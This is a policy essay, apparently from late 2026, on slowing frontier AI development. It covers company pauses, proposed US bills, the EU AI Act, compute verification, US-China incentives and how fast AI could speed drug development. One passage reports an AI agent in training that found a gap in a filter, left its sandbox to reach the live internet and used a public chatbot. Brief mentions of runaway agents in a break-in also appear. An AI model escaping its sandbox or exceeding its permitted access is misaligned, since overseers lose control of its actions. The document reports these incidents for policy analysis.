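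On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a full stop. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed five principles for American law:

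- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them, as Anthropic has done.
- **A speed limit.** After building a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
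- **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block a company from training or using a model whose abilities have outgrown its safety and security.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the first three. On the fifth, he agrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that governments should have the power to block models, but he expects endless disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which an inspector can measure without first settling how dangerous a model is.

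### How much time do Anthropic's steps buy?

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, before developers shape its behaviour. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal numbers that a thief could copy. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

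*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic to delay training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases slows diffusion, but it does little to slow development if the company can keep using the unreleased models in its own research.

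Anthropic's new waiting period does limit that use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds a 14-day wait per generation of Claude absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will build six more generations before it can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. He considers even this total generous, because there may be fewer than six generations left and research may continue during the waits.

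Lifland also gets small numbers, from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates from a model with very uncertain inputs. The figures for the longer wait assume that companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every incremental improvement. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. He still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice for longer ones.

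Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. It could matter more than the total of 84 days suggests, because a fixed wait has a larger effect as AI development speeds up. Two extra weeks change little when a new generation takes several months, but they would halve the pace if each generation took only two weeks to build and could not start without the previous one's help. About 13 generations could then be built in a year instead of 26, and only three or four with a 90-day wait. In practice, the wait would slow development less than this, since people and older models can keep working during it. Anthropic would also have to keep its promise when breaking it would be most profitable.

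### OpenAI's pause and its proposed limits

OpenAI slowed down because one of its safeguards failed. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), on 20 September an AI agent was training on a search task that should have used only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all work in which they used tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further.

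The pause covered far more than the faulty run, and OpenAI later said that it came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI had a specific fault to repair and could resume once it was fixed, so the pause didn't commit the company to developing AI more slowly.

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on AI and published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". A week later, on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety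 methods and human abilities improve, but before a model passes each threshold, its developer would have to show that the safeguards are sufficient. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, since a limit forbids nothing if nobody has set its starting value or checks compliance. However, requiring a company to prove its safeguards before each step would be a big change if somebody enforced it. Altman and Brockman also say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.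 By that standard, the first limit may be close, because OpenAI's staff already can't always tell whether a model thinks it is in training.

Perplexity may not be the best measure for such limits. It has already diverged from other measures of ability, so a model could stay within a perplexity limit and still be more capable than the limit was meant to allow. Publishing the scores also shows rivals how close they are to one another, which increases the danger in the race model. But companies can't agree on a limit without some shared measure, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

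### Should a leading company stop alone?

Some critics want a leading company to stop regardless of what its rivals do, which they call SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). The term also covers employees who resign and warn the press and governments. Häggström supports it because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so.

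The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued the opposite in *Against SURA*. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his explanation that he would still most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. But he also wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies move as fast as they can, build dangerous AI well before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it only when a less careful rival was about to overtake them.

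*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, makes an economic argument: safety takes money and time, so a company can afford monitoring and delays only if it has a lead and some market power. The post argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so he sees less need for an immediate stop.

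The race model supports part of this argument. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If rivals speed up as much as the leader does, everyone reaches dangerous AI sooner with the same gap between them. Plan C also requires the leader to slow down later, when its model is worth more than ever.

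Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an excellent reason not to stop. He also argues that people who leave the big AI companies and raise the alarm do have an effect. However, he thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than their essays suggest.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares plan C with openly nationalistic calls to win the race in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He says Alexander's version sounds wiser and kinder but uses the same reasoning: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we must build it first. This is a strong objection, because every company in the race can believe that about itself, and if several of them follow plan C, they are racing. Buterin claims only medium confidence, and the objection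 leaves open what a company should do if it stops and nobody follows.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to limit that loss in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't pause as well. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. But it would have to decide whether rivals had really paused. Irving acknowledges that this would mean acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do, so a conditional pause may be no easier to obtain than an unconditional one.

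### What restraint has cost so far

An AI company can hold back while its rivals continue, as two did in the autumn. OpenAI stopped work on its best models, and Anthropic postponed a major training run even though no accident had forced it to. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind released several Gemini 4 models.

Neither company has published an estimate of what it lost. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the cause, but investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster. They may have liked the caution or thought six weeks too short to matter. Either way, we can't tell from the share price how Anthropic would behave if a delay threatened its market position.

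Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is right for the industry, yet his company has adopted one of only 14 days. The gap may partly reflect caution about an untried procedure, since he calls the 14-day wait an experiment. But rivalry is the more obvious explanation, and it fits the race model, in which each team would accept strict safety if the others had to accept it too.

Amodei hopes that good examples can partly substitute for rules, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its own safety standard is still far too low.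 Practices that barely slow a company down probably spread this way more easily than those that cause long delays. A rival can admit outside evaluators without losing much time, but it could lose its lead by waiting three months.

Amodei thinks alignment researchers could use another year or two. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's waiting period will give them a few weeks. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. No company has yet shown that it would accept even a one-year delay while its competitors kept going. Delays that long would probably require rules binding every frontier company, which Amodei and Altman can ask for but cannot impose.

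## Can governments set the pace?

A company that wants its rivals to slow down with it needs a government to make them. The government has to find out who is building what and have the legal power to stop it. It also needs some assurance that developers in other countries will stop too, because otherwise stopping its own may only let foreign developers get ahead.

### Counting chips

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much specialised equipment. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

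California's frontier AI law begins to apply to training runs at 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing it in 100 days requires about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site like that, and the local power company knows about it.

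Inspectors could use chipmakers' sales records to pick a random sample of chips and check that they are where their owners say they are. If an owner has secretly moved 1% of its chips elsewhere, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers will reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time. A chip could also confirm its rough location by answering a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the server gets the answer within a millisecond of sending the signal, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

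It is harder to find out what the chips are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training, along with the data they used. An inspector would pick a few segments of the training run at random, repeat the computation from one snapshot to the next, and check that the results match the saved snapshots. This can show that the developer described a declared run accurately. To rule out undeclared runs, the inspector also has to account for what the chips did the rest of the time.

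*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to evade several of these checks at once. But engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of the technology, so a government that wanted a verified limit on AI this winter would have to rely mainly on chip counts, site visits and interviews.

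### Why a limit on computing power wears out

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A developer with 5,000 hidden H100s would need about 580 days for the run described above, which gives inspectors a good chance of finding the site in time. After that tenfold fall, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 58 days.

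The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 that a small cluster could train a model that performed close to the best American models of the time. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about two months. Developers also now use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a model attempt tasks. The copies need to exchange data less often than the chips in an ordinary training run, so a developer can spread them over several smaller sites.

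Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, also weaken government limits on AI. A developer who starts from one can skip the most expensive stage of training, and no government can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

A limit therefore has to tighten over time or also cover research into better methods. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, so governments would be policing universities and small firms as well as a few giant companies. They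 would also have to judge which research papers are dangerous.

The burden of a limit thus depends on when governments impose it. If they act while frontier training still needs tens of thousands of chips, they can leave nearly everyone else alone. A slower pace also keeps verification workable for longer, because researchers need computing power to discover more efficient training methods. If AI systems start finding those methods much faster, the computing power needed to reach a given capability will halve in less than eight months.

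### Influence without a law

American officials already have some influence over frontier models, though Congress hasn't passed a law granting it. An executive order in June created a 30-day window in which companies can show new models to the government before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised a framework for testing the models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

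In practice, companies seem to treat the reviews as more than a courtesy. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), based on a CNBC report, describes officials choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. OpenAI also restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

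This is a form of command, since officials asked for a restriction and got one. It is fragile because the government might have no legal way to compel a company that refused. Like Anthropic's pause in releases, it also does little to slow research inside a company. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the review would leave out cheaper open models, which nobody can withdraw after a mistake.

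### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres where AI runs, did not sign.

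The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
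4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

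*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board reviews by then, but the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

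Auditors could help a government learn what companies are building, if it receives their findings, but auditors can't slow development. An auditor might find that a company's controls work perfectly while its models improve twice as fast as before.

### The bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, proposed during those months, relies on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

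Three stronger proposals were on the table by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far the government could go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
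- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** is a licensing law. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended acts that their models commit against outsiders.

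Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A bound on inputs could resemble the cap on research computing that Lifland prefers, and would be easier to enforce than a bound on capabilities.

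Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every four months, as on METR's chart, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but only against serious and immediate dangers, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An official could use this power against a model that was already attacking power stations. It would be much harder to justify against a laboratory whose research was merely going too fast, although Yudkowsky and Soares would say that is when a halt could still work.

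Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason objects that the list of traits already fits existing products. This problem is hard to avoid, because a ban that applied only to unmistakable superintelligence would come too late. Its drafters therefore have to name warning signs, and useful systems may already show some of them. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. To enforce it, officials would have to decide how much help from AI makes research illegal.

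### What is law now

The strictest AI rules in force in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI policy well beyond the United States. But the state can't use SB 53 to block a release or stop a training run.

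The European Union can do more. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it left the duties on model developers in place.

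European officials could therefore heavily fine a careless company that sells in Europe. They have little power over a model that an American company uses only for its own research, because the EU's AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it lets a government do |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing new |
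| Federal review of new models | Voluntary and unpublished | See models early and press companies to restrict access |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Demand safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Law | Demand risk assessments, fine developers, take models off the European market |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refuse permission to release a model |
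| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block models, and limit the growth of abilities or of the inputs to development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Outlaw superintelligence and its listed precursors, and pause advanced development |

No American or European law lets a government set a general speed limit on frontier AI. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, but even if the SAFE AI Act became law in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028.

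### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The warning that a pause would favour whoever ignored it is mostly about China. Its government could get the most powerful AI first and use it for surveillance, for cyberattacks or to coerce other countries. A treaty might not prevent this, because China could cheat, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Cheating is harder to hide in democracies, where journalists and whistleblowers can speak more freely, so some of the checks Baker and colleagues describe would work better on American laboratories than on Chinese ones.

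Supporters of a limit reply that both sides can gain from one that they can verify. An invented example shows when this is true. Two governments each score an outcome 3 if both keep to a limit and 1 if both race. A government that cheats while the other holds back gets 4, and the one that held back gets 0. Without inspections, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* before it gains anything, after which both sides race. Cheating is then worth

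4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*,

which is less than 3 if *q* is above one third. Inspections don't have to be perfect. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, however, *q* would have to be above 78%. Recursive self-improvement could make an agreement harder in just this way, by raising the value of a small lead.

The reply also depends on what governments believe about alignment. If both think that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, cheating may be worth less than 3 even if nobody is watching, and each side needs only enough inspection to reassure itself that the other believes this too. If one side thinks it can control the superintelligence, it will again be tempted to cheat.

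China might agree. Since August 2023, its government has required companies to pass security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public, so it is willing to restrain its industry, at least to protect its political control. In July 2025 it proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither step proves it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. American politicians who assume it wouldn't could find out by making an offer.

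### Export controls

The United States can also slow China's AI development without China's agreement. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. As in the race model, a larger lead leaves more room for precautions. But the policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than those China could then legally buy, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

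Some chips also get past the controls. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in December 2026 at which members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would depend on the same records, and anyone violating it would use smuggled chips.

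Export controls and agreements can work against each other. A chip ban encourages China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. Chinese leaders may also see any proposed limit as a way to keep China in second place. But the United States could offer access to chips in return for inspections.

### Hotlines and declarations

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on little about AI so far. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After something like the Hugging Face break-in, an incident hotline between the two countries would let one government tell the other that runaway agents, not its armed forces, were behind the attack, which might prevent a war. But a hotline doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, and a government can only warn others about incidents that its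 companies have noticed and reported.

Other governments have begun to ask for broader agreements. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, so the Paris Call has fewer of the most important participants.

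Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 is a more promising place to negotiate than a group made up only of willing countries, because it includes the United States and China. But so far Burnham and Guterres have only set goals for negotiations, and no state has accepted a limit on its developers.

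### What voters want

Most Americans would like a slower pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". Respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for a slowdown, such as a lead over China or earlier cures for diseases, so the poll is better evidence of unease than of support for a particular law.

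Public unease may already have changed what politicians propose. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But the summer's break-ins happened in the same months, and AI companies began asking for regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited the rogue agents and the experts' warnings. Public opinion probably made it safer for politicians to act on such warnings, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the warnings.

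The November elections are only modest evidence that governments can set the pace of AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the results made strong AI legislation much more likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. To pass a law, they would still need either the signature of a president who wants AI companies to police themselves or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

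## How fast could AI cure disease?

Slowing AI development might also delay cures. The harm to patients would depend on how quickly AI can produce treatments and how much of their wait has nothing to do with AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei made the most ambitious detailed prediction, that AI could compress the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10.

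### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's decade begins when someone builds "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it might exist as early as 2026. Today's models fit part of that description, but they still do poorly at open-ended research. He thinks people could use powerful AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan.

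Amodei imagines AI as a biologist that designs experiments and directs people or robots to run them. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue hundreds at once. Amodei concludes that enough AI talent could speed up these discoveries tenfold.

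Dario Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. Economists ask how much a firm gains from one more worker or machine, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example that extra pilots don't help much when there are no planes left. AI faces similar limits because cells take time to grow, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and the law requires trials in people.

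The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that post, expects slower progress than Amodei does because he gives more weight to human failings and institutions. Other critics find Amodei too cautious. They argue that AI won't stop improving once it is slightly smarter than the best scientists, and that much more capable systems could find ways around most of these limits.

Many of the limits are physical. Inserting new DNA into cells, which molecular biologists do for almost every experiment, can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, adds that biologists can't predict even simple results, such as whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. However clever an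 AI system is, it can't explain a result like that until someone makes measurements.

Amodei's argument is convincing about discoveries, but developing treatments from them also takes time. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in late 2023. Smarter researchers might have saved most of the 25 years before 2012, but they would have had less effect on the next eleven.

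### From a target to a patient

To make a drug, developers first choose a target, usually a protein they think drives the disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then test it in animals and finally in people.

| Step | Question | Usual time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | What should the drug act on, and which compound does that? | 4 to 5 years | Unknown, but low |
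| Animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | About a year | Varies widely |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 52% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | About a year | 91% |
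| Delivery | Can patients get it? | Years, sometimes decades | Varies widely |

The trial sizes and times are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates are industry averages from the 2010s, and multiplying them gives an overall success rate of about 8%. The FDA gives different rates for each phase, including only 25 to 30% for phase 3, but its figures also imply that more than nine in ten drugs fail.

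Clinical development takes longer than the phases themselves because companies also have to recruit patients, analyse results and raise money between trials. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median clinical development time of 8.3 years and estimates of $879 million to $2.6 billion for the average cost per approved drug. Cancer drugs do worse than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that their three phases take 10.8 years on average and that fewer than 5% get through.

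A typical drug takes almost 14 years to develop, with 4.5 years for discovery, one for animal tests and 8.3 in the clinic. If AI found the target and the molecule overnight but nothing else changed, a drug would still take a little over nine years. That would save about a third of the time, roughly as much as halving the clinical phase and leaving discovery alone. Only one round of trials at today's length would fit into ten years, the upper end of Amodei's range. Medicine could still advance a great deal in that time if most of the new treatments were independent of one another. But researchers often learn from one drug's trial what the next drug should do, and they could do that only once in ten years.

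AI could also make more drugs succeed. Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 520 pass it, 151 of those pass phase 2, and regulators approve 79. If the phase 2 success rate doubled to 58%, 302 drugs would reach phase 3 and regulators would approve 158. Patients would get twice as many new medicines, but each would take just as long to reach them.

Companies would also have to pay for twice as many phase 3 trials, which are the most expensive kind. If they could afford only 151, they would still get 79 approved drugs, but would need only half as many candidates. Money for trials already seems short. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that when Ben Liu, who runs the drug company Formation Bio, offered a promising drug to a large firm, he was told, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*,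 likewise expects AI to create a backlog of candidates. These views may be too pessimistic about the long run, because investors should be willing to pay for more trials if drugs become more likely to pass them.

### How AI-designed drugs are doing

The best test so far is rentosertib, a pill from the company Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose a protein called TNIK as the target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from choosing the target to having a candidate for further testing in about 18 months, instead of the usual four to five years.

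After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned 71 Chinese patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and a few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

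That is encouraging, because these patients normally keep losing lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years. A phase 3 trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient. The trial will give about 320 patients in China either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

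Rentosertib first entered human trials in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. If it is approved in 2029 or 2030, its clinical development will have taken eight or nine years, about the same as for an ordinary drug. AI saved Insilico roughly three years at the start but apparently hasn't saved any time since.

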